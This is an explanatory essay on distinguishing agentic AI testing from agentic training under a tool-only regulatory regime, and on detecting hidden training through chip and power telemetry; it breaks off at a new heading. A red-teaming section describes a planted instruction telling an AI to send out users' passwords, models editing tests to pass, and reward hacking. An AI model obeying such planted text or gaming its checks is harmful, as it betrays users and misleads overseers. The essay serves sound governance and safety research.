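# Telling agentic evaluation from agentic training when both use the same environments

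## Why a ban on training agents still needs agents to be tested

An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last. An AI tool, as several researchers and campaigners now use the term, does a task that a person sets and leaves the important decisions to people. A tool-only regime is a set of rules that permits AI systems used as tools and forbids building autonomous general agents.

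A ban on training agents that still allows testing them is difficult in practice because the same software serves both purposes. Developers make a model a better agent by having it attempt multi-step tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model according to the scores. Regulators need the first two steps to find out whether a model is already an agent, so the rules have to forbid the adjusting and protect the scoring.

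### What the proposals would permit and forbid

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sorts AI systems by three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope and handles tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best. The institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all three. A system's risk tier depends on how many of the properties it has to a high degree, and the developer's duties depend on the tier.

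| Tier | What puts a system there | Duty for training | Duty for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming (attempts to make the system fail or cause harm) |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Official approval of a numerical bound on the risk of major harm |
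| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan in advance | Official certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ a second in use | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, falls in tier 1 because it beats any human at one narrow job. The institute put OpenAI's o3 in tier 2 because it judged the model to be both general and intelligent.

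Only tier 4 is banned outright, and a count of operations does not distinguish teaching a model chemistry from teaching it to run errands on a computer. The tiers do not mention agentic training, which means changing a model to make it better at multi-step tasks with tools. A developer could even build a tier 3 system, given proof that people can always switch it off. The institute accordingly defines "Tool AI" as AI that people can control, with a level of assurance that matches its tier.

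Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, draws the boundary in similar terms in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, where he describes Tool AI as "a controllable tool for human use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement". He would allow narrow systems, general systems at human but not superhuman level, and clever general "oracles" that stay passive. He would also allow composite systems of several AI components and ordinary programs, provided that people can monitor how they work together and no single component comes close to AGI. He would forbid any system that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from May 2026, he discusses his newer essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, and argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed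 by liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the model.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went further in 2025, when he and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to be non-agentic. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with an explicit measure of its uncertainty, but would take no actions in the world.

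A flat ban on agentic training is stricter than the institute's tiers, but it has the advantage of taking effect earlier. Regulators find autonomy in a finished system, and by then the developer may have lost or leaked a copy. Anyone who wants to enforce the limit that Aguirre or Bengio proposes will probably want a rule like this eventually.

### Why regulators must test tools as agents

The Future of Life Institute defines autonomy as something a system can do, so nobody can determine it from a product description. The institute gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of a system without strong autonomy. That is reasonable when the model is used in a chat window, where it receives a question, returns some text and stops. But a developer can also connect the model to a harness, a program that passes the model's outputs to tools and returns the results to the model, so that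 it can act repeatedly. Whether the model then makes progress on a long task has to be tested by giving it such tasks, because asking it questions only shows how well it answers them.

The definition of generality makes this worse. A general model does things that nobody trained it to do, so a developer could truthfully report that it never trained a model as an agent and still have built one. If a tier 2 model also proves strongly autonomous, it moves to tier 3, and the developer needs a formal proof instead of a numerical bound on risk. The tier 3 duty for training must be met before training starts, but autonomy can be observed only once there is a model to test. A developer who wants to comply would therefore have to keep testing intermediate versions.

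Aguirre's account of control implies a great deal of testing. Insofar as a tool is autonomous, he wants a guarantee that limits its scope of action, meaning a probability and a reason to believe it. In Keep The Future Human he hopes to get such numbers from mathematical proof, though he grants that proof works today only for quite short programs and simple properties. The alternative is to run the system many times and count failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So a regulator who wants 95% confidence that a tool oversteps its limits less than once in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, and more if any fail. An honest tool-only regime would therefore produce many agentic test runs, so a high volume of them would be poor evidence of secret training.

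Tests also tend to underestimate what models can do, and regulators would need to watch for this. Completing a long task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail because of a clumsy harness or poor instructions rather than a lack of ability. A developer who wants its model placed in a lower tier has little reason to improve either one.

### One bug, as a test and as a training step

Suppose a library of date functions counts one day too few whenever a period includes 29 February, and a user has complained. A developer asks a language model to fix the bug. The model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities.

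To use the job as a test, the developer sets up an environment containing a copy of the code repository in a sandbox (a space sealed off from other systems), tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, and a grader. The harness shows the model the complaint. The model replies with a command that searches for the faulty function, and the harness runs the command and returns the result. The model opens the file, writes a few lines that reproduce the mistake, changes the function, reruns those lines and outputs a message that it has finished. These steps make up one episode. The grader then runs twenty checks that the model has never seen, some on leap years and some on ordinary ones, and awards 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails. The harness stores the prompts, outputs, tool calls, results and score in a transcript.

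The model picks its tokens partly by chance, so the developer runs the task 64 times. If 16 episodes succeed, the developer records a 25% success rate. Doing the same with a few hundred other bugs completes an agentic evaluation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

For a training step the developer changes nothing so far. The same model makes the same 64 attempts and 16 succeed. Now, though, the grader's score serves as a reward, and another program uses it to alter the weights. This is reinforcement learning: the model improves from scores on its own attempts, with no worked answers to copy. For each transcript the program computes a gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how much a tiny increase in that weight would raise or lower the (log) probability of the actions in that transcript. In its simplest form the weight update is

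Δθ = η · (1/N) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) · ∇θ log P(actions in episode i)

Here θ is the weights, N is the number of episodes (64), Rᵢ is the reward of episode i, b is the average reward (0.25) and η is a small number that sets the step size. Each successful transcript gets a factor of +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. The update makes the model slightly more likely to do what it did in the 16 successes and slightly less likely to do what it did in the 48 failures. Developers use more elaborate versions built from the same parts, many of which limit the size of each step.

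The altered model then tries the next batch of bugs, and the cycle repeats for perhaps thousands of steps. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different points.

An observer inside the sandbox could not tell which of the two was going on. The commands, the error messages and the score are the same, and the developer could put the transcript of a test into a training run without altering a character. Nor does it help that someone designed the grader for measurement. Aguirre remarks in Keep The Future Human that for nearly any well-defined task people can probably construct a score and then train a narrow system to beat humans at it. A regulator's grader is a score of just that sort. The difference between testing and training lies in what happens to the transcript afterwards, possibly on another machine and a month later. (Some practices,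 such as keeping whichever checkpoint tests best, fall between the two.)

### Declared and undeclared computing

Comparing a model's weights before and after a test would show whether it had been trained, if an inspector knew that no other copy existed. But a developer can leave the tested model alone and train a duplicate, so the inspector has to ask about the developer's computing in general. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not gone through formal peer review, addresses this broader question. It draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews to study how a "Prover", a company or a state, could convince a "Verifier" that its large-scale AI work follows agreed rules.

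The Verifier has two questions to answer. The first is whether the declared uses of computing are what the developer says they are. To answer it, the Verifier checks that trained models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. The second is whether there are any undeclared uses. Here the Verifier checks that all the work done in known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. If every check succeeds, no large-scale violation took place. A cheat will target the weakest check, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as that check.

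In the date library example, the developer declares that it tested a certain checkpoint on several hundred bugs, with 64 attempts at each. The question about declared computing is whether that checkpoint really produced the transcripts, and whether the same job also computed gradients and changed some weights. The question about undeclared computing is whether chips that the developer never mentioned used the transcripts to train a copy. The developer could describe the test truthfully and still have trained a hidden copy, and even a complete count of its chips would not reveal a training run that it had labelled as a test.

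Legitimate tests also need verification. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main difficulties are ensuring that the right model is evaluated, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. To ensure that the right model is evaluated, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can run only code both parties have approved. The inspector could then confirm that the weights and code under test match those the developer trains or deploys. They doubt that existing chips would resist attacks by a well-resourced state.

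An inspector also cannot rely only on testing products on the market. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss systems a developer uses only in private, that a dishonest developer might recognize the test and fake its results, and that an inspector may want to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour. The last point matters here because a ban on agentic training is a rule about how models are trained.

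This work is harder to apply to small-scale training. Baker and colleagues cover computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns from a mass of data, and say that agreements may later have to cover post-training, the further adjustment of an existing model. The bug-fixing practice described above is post-training, and a modest programme of it might fall below the thresholds these researchers have in mind.

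### The question and five answers

Few authors have asked specifically how an inspector who allows agentic testing can make sure that it does not turn into agentic training. Most of the evidence comes from work on verifying AI training in general, and applying it to this question takes some inference.

One option is to monitor the chips, since computing gradients and updating weights may leave physical signs that a plain test does not. An inspector could instead check the data used in a developer's declared training runs, to keep out transcripts of agentic episodes. The environment's usage logs might also help, if developers use an environment differently when testing a model than when training it. A government could restrict who runs the environments and who keeps the transcripts. Or it could stop trying to distinguish testing from training and apply one rule to every agentic run.

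## How one environment serves testing, red-teaming and training

Several open-source packages support the approach in the leap-year example. A developer writes the tasks, tools and grader once and then chooses, with a command or a few lines of configuration, whether to measure a model on them or train it. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing power and training software for AI, publishes one of these packages, a library named verifiers. The *Overview* of the library's older version lists reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation among the uses of a single environment.

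### How the packages divide the work

*verifiers v1*, Prime Intellect's July 2026 announcement of a rewrite, splits an environment into a taskset, a harness and a runtime. The taskset holds the data, the tools and the scoring rule. The harness may be a bare loop or a full coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex. The runtime is where the episode runs, such as a container on the developer's own machine or a rented cloud sandbox. For the leap-year bug, the taskset would contain the complaint, the repository and the twenty hidden checks, and the developer could run it with any compatible harness. The developer labels the scoring function "reward" even when the job is only a test.

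Harbor, another framework for running agents in sandboxes, makes a similar division. According to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a conference talk, Harbor includes a registry of task sets for both training and evaluation. Harbor's developers explain in their *RL* guide that reinforcement learning on Harbor tasks generally means generating episodes and recording their tokens and rewards. A test already generates episodes and records their scores, so the only additional data to record is the tokens.

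Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, has a framework called OpenEnv in which each environment runs as a server and users connect to it as clients. *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to connect an environment to TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The trainer opens a session for each attempt, resets the environment, offers the environment's functions to the model as tools, carries out the model's calls and reads the score at the end. A test program could make the same requests in the same order. Hugging Face advises developers to run a few episodes by hand before training to check that the scores make sense.

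The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built and published Inspect, a framework for evaluations. An Inspect task consists of a dataset, a solver that runs the model on each item, and a scorer, and Inspect saves a log of each episode. These parts correspond closely to the ones above. Judging by this design, a developer could probably convert the logs into training data, but the design doesn't show whether or how often developers do so.

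### From the first call to the weight update

Suppose a developer wants to test a model on Terminal-Bench 2, a public set of 89 tasks that an agent does through a computer's command line. In verifiers, the calls run in this order:

1. The developer writes a short configuration file that names the model, the taskset and the harness, and starts the job with the library's evaluation command.
2. The library starts worker processes, and each worker loads the taskset and the harness.
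3. For each episode, a worker starts a fresh runtime and prepares the task inside it.
4. The harness asks for the model's first output. The request goes to an interception server, a program that sits between the sandbox and the machines running the model. It forwards the request and returns the reply.
5. The harness carries out the commands in the reply and asks again, until the agent stops. Meanwhile the interception server builds up the transcript.
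6. The scoring function examines the result and returns a number.
7. The worker saves the transcript and shuts down the runtime.

A test ends here, but for training, the developer launches prime-rl, Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning program. According to the company's *Architecture*, prime-rl's coordinating process, the orchestrator, creates the same kind of workers as an evaluation does, and they load the same tasksets and harnesses.

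The first difference comes at step 4. In a test, the interception server relays each request and reply exactly, to avoid interfering with the agent. In training, the software converts the conversation into tokens itself and sends those to the model's server. The server returns the exact tokens the model chose, with the log-probability of each, and the software adds them to the transcript. The harness receives its reply as usual.

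This difference alone does not make the job a training run, because a developer could store the same numbers during a test and never use them. Prime Intellect's *prime-rl* documentation describes the decisive steps, which come after scoring. The orchestrator calculates each episode's advantage, a measure of how well the episode did compared with other attempts, and groups the episodes into batches. A separate process, the trainer, then takes a batch, computes gradients and changes the weights. The orchestrator passes the new weights to the servers that run the model. The training run therefore starts to differ from the test when the trainer takes its first batch.

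Training runs also contain tests. In Prime Intellect's *Training* guide, the configuration lists training and evaluation environments under separate headings. prime-rl runs the evaluations every 100 steps by default and logs them separately from training. Both kinds of entry describe an environment in the same way, so a developer could turn a test into training material by moving its entry to the other heading.

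In one published example, the company trains GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on a collection of coding tasks and tests it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The whole job takes two days on six servers with Nvidia H200 chips, so it would fall below a threshold at the scale that Baker and colleagues considered.

### Two modes of one environment

*Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation*, the documentation for the Hermes agent from the open-model developer Nous Research, describes a single environment class that defines the tasks, runs the agent and scores the result. The command the user runs determines whether the environment is used for testing or training. The "evaluate" command runs a benchmark and reports the scores. The "process" command runs episodes and saves them with their scores in a file for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example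 transcripts. The "serve" command connects the environment to a live reinforcement learning run and sends the scored episodes back for training.

The program has two modes for getting the model's outputs. In Phase 1, it calls an ordinary commercial API, which returns text, and uses placeholders for the exact tokens. In Phase 2, the developer runs the model on a server that also returns the exact tokens and their log-probabilities. Nous Research recommends Phase 2 for full reinforcement learning.

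Phase 1, however, covers both evaluation and the generation of fine-tuning data. An inspector who treated stored probabilities as the sign of training would find none, even though the developer could later train a model on the saved file. The developer could also train one model on transcripts from another. Nous Research's example of the "process" command uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model whose weights Anthropic does not release.

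Even an environment intended only for testing can start from training software. Nous Research's recipe for a test-only benchmark keeps the functions that collect and score training data but makes them return nothing. To train in it, a developer would have to write working versions of those functions, which is a modest job for someone who already has the grader.

### Training inside the working harness

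Regulators will want to test a model in the harness that its customers use, because the harness affects the score. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified in three coding harnesses. With the same weights, the model solved 64.0% of the problems in OpenHands SDK, 62.4% in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and 57.2% in OpenCode.

Developers have a similar reason to train in the harness they ship. Du and colleagues also tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model that another group built by further training an open base model. It beat its base by 3.4 percentage points in Claude Code but trailed it by 0.4 in OpenHands SDK. They could not isolate the cause, but the result suggests that what a model learns in one harness may not carry over to another.

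Harness-native training trains the model inside the working harness without changing the harness's code. In the older arrangement, the trainer runs the loop, calling the model for each turn, carrying out its tool calls and returning the results. A commercial coding agent has its own planner, tools and stopping rule, so a trainer that took over the loop would be training the model for a different product. Du and colleagues instead place a proxy between the unmodified agent and the model. The agent works in a fresh sandbox while the proxy records the tokens and log-probabilities of each model call. When the agent finishes, the grader scores the result, and the trainer updates the weights and pushes them to the servers that handle the agent's next calls. Hugging Face offers an experimental version of this method for OpenCode.

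During training, the harness does only what it would do for a customer. In a sample of 3,699 training episodes, the agent's work took 91% of the average running time and grading took about 4%.

The grader can remain the same too. Hugging Face reserves the function "verify" for measuring how correct the outcome was, so that developers can reuse it for evaluation, and recommends a separate function for the training reward. The reward function might turn a partial score into pass or fail, subtract a penalty if the agent never ran its code, or discard an episode that could not be scored. The trainer makes these adjustments after the grader has finished, so someone who inspected only the sandbox would find the grader used for testing but not the reward function.

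#### Why the trainer wants exact tokens

A harness may shorten or reformat the conversation between turns. Converting the saved text back into tokens can then give a slightly different sequence from the one that the model produced, which matters because many training methods depend on a ratio of probabilities. For episode i, Du and colleagues use

σᵢ = (P_new / P_old)^(1/nᵢ)

P_new is the probability that the current weights give to everything the model wrote in the episode, P_old is the probability under the weights that produced it, and nᵢ is the number of tokens that the model wrote. The exponent turns the ratio into an average change per token. The trainer multiplies σᵢ by the episode's advantage,

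Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + δ)

where rᵢ is the episode's score, r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a group of attempts at the same task, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Bounds on σᵢ limit how far one batch can push the model.

If two of eight attempts at the leap-year bug succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

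The recorded probabilities allow a check on this arithmetic. When the trainer in LEGO-RL recalculated them, its values had a median correlation of at least 0.998 with the proxy's in each harness. A developer who has kept the exact tokens and the old checkpoint can therefore calculate the probabilities later, so an inspector who finds tokens without probabilities cannot rule out training.

#### A test that chooses the training tasks

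Du and colleagues screened their tasks for difficulty because a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score. They began with 36,884 candidates and removed those that were unsuitable or that they could not run and grade reliably, which left 21,681. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, then attempted the remaining tasks, and the team kept the 2,699 that it solved one, two or three times in four trials. In a separate comparison of smaller task sets, training on a random sample of unscreened tasks produced no improvement.

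The screening was an agentic evaluation in every technical respect, but its purpose was to prepare a training run. Prime Intellect similarly advises developers to measure a model before training it and to look for easier tasks if it scores zero across ten or more attempts.

Over 126 training steps, the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified then rose to 70.4% in OpenHands SDK, 68.2% in Claude Code and 66.6% in OpenCode. These are the highest scores from repeated tests during each run, so they probably overstate the method's performance a little. In OpenHands SDK, the average episode also grew from about 47 turns to 83 during training, a drift that repeated tests of one fixed model would not produce.

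### Benchmarks as training tasks, and the reverse

Converting a benchmark for training can take little work. A developer can bring Terminal-Bench 2 into verifiers with a few lines that name the dataset and define an otherwise empty class, because the grader comes with the Harbor tasks. After that, prime-rl can use the benchmark as a training environment. Thinking Machines' *Harbor RL*, a guide to reinforcement learning with that company's tools, uses Terminal-Bench 2.0 as its example of a task set to train on. Nous Research's sample command for training on coding tasks loads HumanEvalPack, which was published as a benchmark.

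Turning training tasks into a test is even easier, because the developer can hold some tasks back from training and run them with the same harness and grader. Prime Intellect uses a toy task, writing text backwards, both for its smallest reinforcement learning example and as a test during supervised fine-tuning.

Developers who want meaningful scores keep training and test tasks separate. Du and colleagues made sure that no code repository in their training set also appeared in SWE-bench Verified. They did this for scientific rather than technical reasons, because the software would have run just as well with the test set as training data.

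A tool-only regime would give developers a reason not to train in a regulator's environment, because doing so would probably raise their models' scores there and risk a stricter tier. But it would not deter a developer that trains a copy of its model there and submits the original.

### Red-teaming with a different goal or grader

Red-teaming can use the same sandbox. In the leap-year example, a red team might add a line to a repository file telling any AI that reads it to send the user's passwords to an outside address. The complaint, the tools and the harness stay the same, and a new grader awards 1 if the model sends anything. The red team could also change only the grader, so that it records whether the model edited the tests to make them pass. Or it could ask the model outright to hide a security hole in its repair and score whether the model complied.

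In verifiers, the taskset contains both the tasks and the grader, so a red team would write a new taskset and keep the harness and runtime. Prime Intellect lets developers use the interception server to rewrite what the model's tools return, in order to block reward hacks, which are tricks that earn the score without doing the task. A red team could use the same function to insert hostile text.

Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogue lists safety tests beside ordinary benchmarks and training environments. One entry, DIPG Safety, combines medical diagnosis with adversarial prompts and risk scores. In another, Sophistry Bench Sprint, the model argues for an assigned answer to a question about a text. Its builders deliberately made the reward easy to game by making it peak when the model uses a certain formatting marker eight times. They also added four checks that detect this trick but do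 not count towards the score. A developer can therefore use the same package to tempt a model to cheat and to measure whether it does.

A red-team score can also be used as a training reward. Rewarding episodes in which the model ignored the planted instruction teaches it to resist such attacks, while reversing the sign of the reward teaches it to steal passwords. A ban on all agentic training would forbid both uses, so developers would lose a direct way of making tools resistant to attack.

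### What is the same and what can differ

The table compares a test or red-team exercise with a reinforcement learning run in the same environment. The last column gives the main reason each feature could mislead an inspector.

| Feature | Test or red-teaming | Reinforcement learning | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Same | Same | Training favours tasks that the model solves some of the time |
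| Tools and harness | Same | Same | Older training methods replace the product's own loop |
| Sandbox | Same | Same | None |
| Grader | Its score is the result | Its score is the reward | The trainer may adjust the score outside the sandbox |
| Number of episodes | Enough for a reliable estimate | Several per task, over many training steps | A strict safety test may also need tens of thousands |
| Checkpoint | Usually one, which stays fixed | A new one after each update or every few updates | Tests during training also use a series of checkpoints |
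| Exact tokens and their probabilities | Unnecessary | Usual for long episodes | A test can store them, and supervised fine-tuning can do without stored probabilities |
| Where transcripts go | To a results file | To the trainer | A developer can send a results file to a trainer later |
| Weight update | None | Follows each batch | It may happen on other machines, in another copy of the model |

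## Watching the chips for signs of weight updates

A training run can differ from a test in many ways, but the weight update is the only difference that training requires. A model that tries to fix ten thousand bugs does not change unless a chip updates its weights. An inspector might therefore ignore the environment and watch the chips for weight updates.

Watching the chips for signs of weight updates would suit a tool-only regime, because a rule about weight updates lets a developer run as many agentic tests as it likes. The inspector doesn't have to read the tasks, which a regulator may want to keep secret, or the transcripts, which may contain a customer's code. A developer would gain little by calling a training run an evaluation, because the chips would still do all of the training computation.

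Testing normally needs only inference, in which the chips pass numbers forwards through the model's layers for each token. Training begins with the same forward pass, over an existing transcript. The chips then work backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, and an optimizer uses it to update the weights. If the model occupies many chips, they also have to combine their gradients before each update. A few methods change weights without gradients, but the usual ones need all these steps, which take time, memory and electricity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass. Training on a given number of tokens therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on them.

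### Rules that limit training and leave inference free

Some proposals for international agreements already depend on telling training from inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The treaty would cap the computing used for training, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Inference would stay legal because Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous advances while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Rahman and Tajdari point out that inspectors would therefore need a way to distinguish inference from training on the chips they monitor.

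For models that predate the agreement, the draft prohibits post-training with more than 10²³ operations. Developers have already published the weights of many of these models, so nobody can prevent their use, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent heavy modification. Monitoring starts at 10²² operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform. Prime Intellect's two-day reinforcement learning example comes close to that threshold. If each of its six servers held the usual eight chips, the run used 96 chip-days, compared with 112 at the threshold.

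A tool-only regime could not simply adopt these numbers, because they too are only counts of operations, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer limits based on what the trained system can do. But if inspectors could detect weight updates, a regime could adopt the underlying idea of regulating those updates and leaving inference alone.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could use chips' power consumption to classify their workloads if a well-resourced state was trying to cheat. They thought it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples to learn from. Researchers have since tried several versions of the idea.

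### Three detectors

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, polling them once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. They did this for 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 training runs, 352 inference runs, and 185 others such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They cut the readings into 30-second windows, reduced each window to 166 summary figures, and trained a random forest (a vote among several hundred decision trees) to separate training from everything else.

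On runs it had not seen, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Most of the work in a tool-only regime's data centres would be legitimate, so even this false alarm rate could make most alarms false. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 windows come from training. The classifier would flag 99 of them and about 303 of the other 9,900, so three in four alarms would be false. An inspector could set a stricter threshold or wait for repeated alarms from the same chips, but might then miss short runs.

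The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. For each of 20 families of disguise, they trained the classifier on the other families and tested it on the held-out one. It averaged 95.2% on disguises that a developer could devise without seeing the classifier. When the person designing the disguise had studied the internals of an earlier version, the classifier caught only 43–87%. The lowest figure was for training with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on, or adapter, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

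All this assumes that the counter readings are genuine, but a company that owns its chips could send the inspector false ones unless the hardware prevents it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by measuring electric current from outside the chip. They put a probe on a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The optimizer's update seemed to be the most recognizable part of training. They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. A version of the classifier hardened against disguises other than the one being tested caught at least 99% of the training for three of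 the four disguises.

A later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses measurements from an H200 NVL, a variant of the same chip. It cites a set of recordings in which training runs for periods during work declared as serving users, which is closer to what an inspector would face.

Few inspectors will be able to put a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what they could learn from a power meter for a whole facility. When many chips train one model together, they compute at high power, then drop to lower power while they exchange gradients, and the cycle repeats about once a second. The facility's power consumption rises and falls with them. Power use during inference has a rhythm too, but the mix of requests changes at every step, which spreads the variation over many frequencies.

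The training rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues instead follow the rhythm through time, with a method borrowed from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. They divide a five-minute recording into N = 36 overlapping frames and compute

V = (1/N) · max [ Σⱼ L(kⱼ, j) − λ · Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

L(k, j) measures how far the signal at frequency k in frame j stands out from the typical level in that frame. A path chooses one frequency, kⱼ, for each frame. The second sum counts how many frequency steps of 0.0625 Hz the path moves between frames, and λ, set to 1, is the penalty per step. V is the best average score that any path achieves. A path can follow a training run's signal as it drifts and keep a high score, whereas random noise rarely contains a steady signal to follow. In one example, a recording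 of inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms on 1% of inference recordings. A fixed-frequency test caught 98% of training when its rhythm was steady, but 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The best disguise the researchers found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Kimpson and colleagues report that disguise reduced throughput by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, and that the disguises that best evade a facility meter need 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

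All the recordings in Kimpson and colleagues' study are synthetic. Their model of training power uses published measurements, but they built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. Rahman and Tajdari used real chips, though never more than eight at once.

A more basic gap is that these studies hardly cover reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs consist of supervised training, two ways of spreading training over several chips, LoRA, and disguised training, with no reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues simulate synchronous training, fine-tuning and inference. Gargiulo and Kulp sort recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, without a separate class for reinforcement learning. The three studies give good reason to think inspectors can detect gradient computation, but whether inspectors can detect agentic training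 depends on where and when a reinforcement learning run computes its gradients.

### Episodes on one set of chips, updates on another

Much of a reinforcement learning run is inference. In the simplest arrangement, the chips generate a batch of episodes, wait for the slowest to finish, update the weights and start again. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of such runs, which trained language models to reason. Generating episodes took 49% of the average step, or 58% when the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. They cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and more than 90%.

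Waiting for the slowest episode wastes a lot of chip time, especially with agents, because some use tools for much longer than others. Asynchronous reinforcement learning deals with this by using one pool of chips to generate episodes continuously while another trains on the finished ones and sends back new weights. In RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a published system for post-training large models, a fully asynchronous run won't start unless the two pools are separate.

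In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench, with 32 chips generating episodes and 8 training. Even with four times as many chips, generating episodes took 81.8% of the running time, about 4.5 times as long as training. Multiplying each stage's chips by its time puts inference at about 95% of the working chip-time.

A rule such as the draft treaty's would have to specify whether generating episodes counts as training. If it counted only the gradient work, a run like this could use nearly twenty times the chip-time counted as training. If it also counted the episodes, an inspector would have to know which ones the developer meant for training, and watching the chips was supposed to make that unnecessary.

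Chips in the episode pool do the same work as chips in an evaluation. They run the current model forwards, pause while a tool runs, process what it returns and continue, with no backward pass and no optimizer. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers generate episodes with the same inference engines they use for deployment. In RadixArk's system, an evaluation can run on the same chips that were producing training episodes a moment earlier. A detector attached to these chips should correctly classify their work as inference.

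The smaller pool of chips computes the gradients, and it provides less evidence of training than the accuracy figures suggest. In Zhu and colleagues' setup, the training stage took about 164 seconds. If episodes took 4.5 times as long and the two stages overlapped, the training chips would work for less than three minutes in every twelve and then wait for more episodes. A detector on each chip could probably detect training despite these gaps. If the chips train 22% of the time and an inspector checks them at twenty random moments, the chance that every check misses training is 0.78²⁰, or under 1%. This assumes that the developer cannot predict the checks and that the detector correctly identifies training when a check coincides with it.

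Detecting training is harder with a meter on the whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues still detected the main training run every time when its share of the power was as low as 20%, but the rest went to smaller training and fine-tuning runs. In a reinforcement learning facility, most of the rest would go to episodes, whose power consumption varies more irregularly. They also found that training remained detectable when unrelated work took half the load, but nobody in these studies tested a facility where 80% of the chips generate episodes and the other 20% train only part of the time.

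The division between pools is also less strict in practice than diagrams suggest. Zhu and colleagues' system lends idle training chips to the episode pool and takes them back when the next batch is ready, so a single chip may do inference for several minutes, compute gradients for a few, and go back to inference. The episode pool can also grow and shrink, since developers add spare or interruptible cloud capacity when they can get it. An inspector who classified each chip only once, at the start of a job, could easily get it wrong.

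### What the delivery of new weights could reveal

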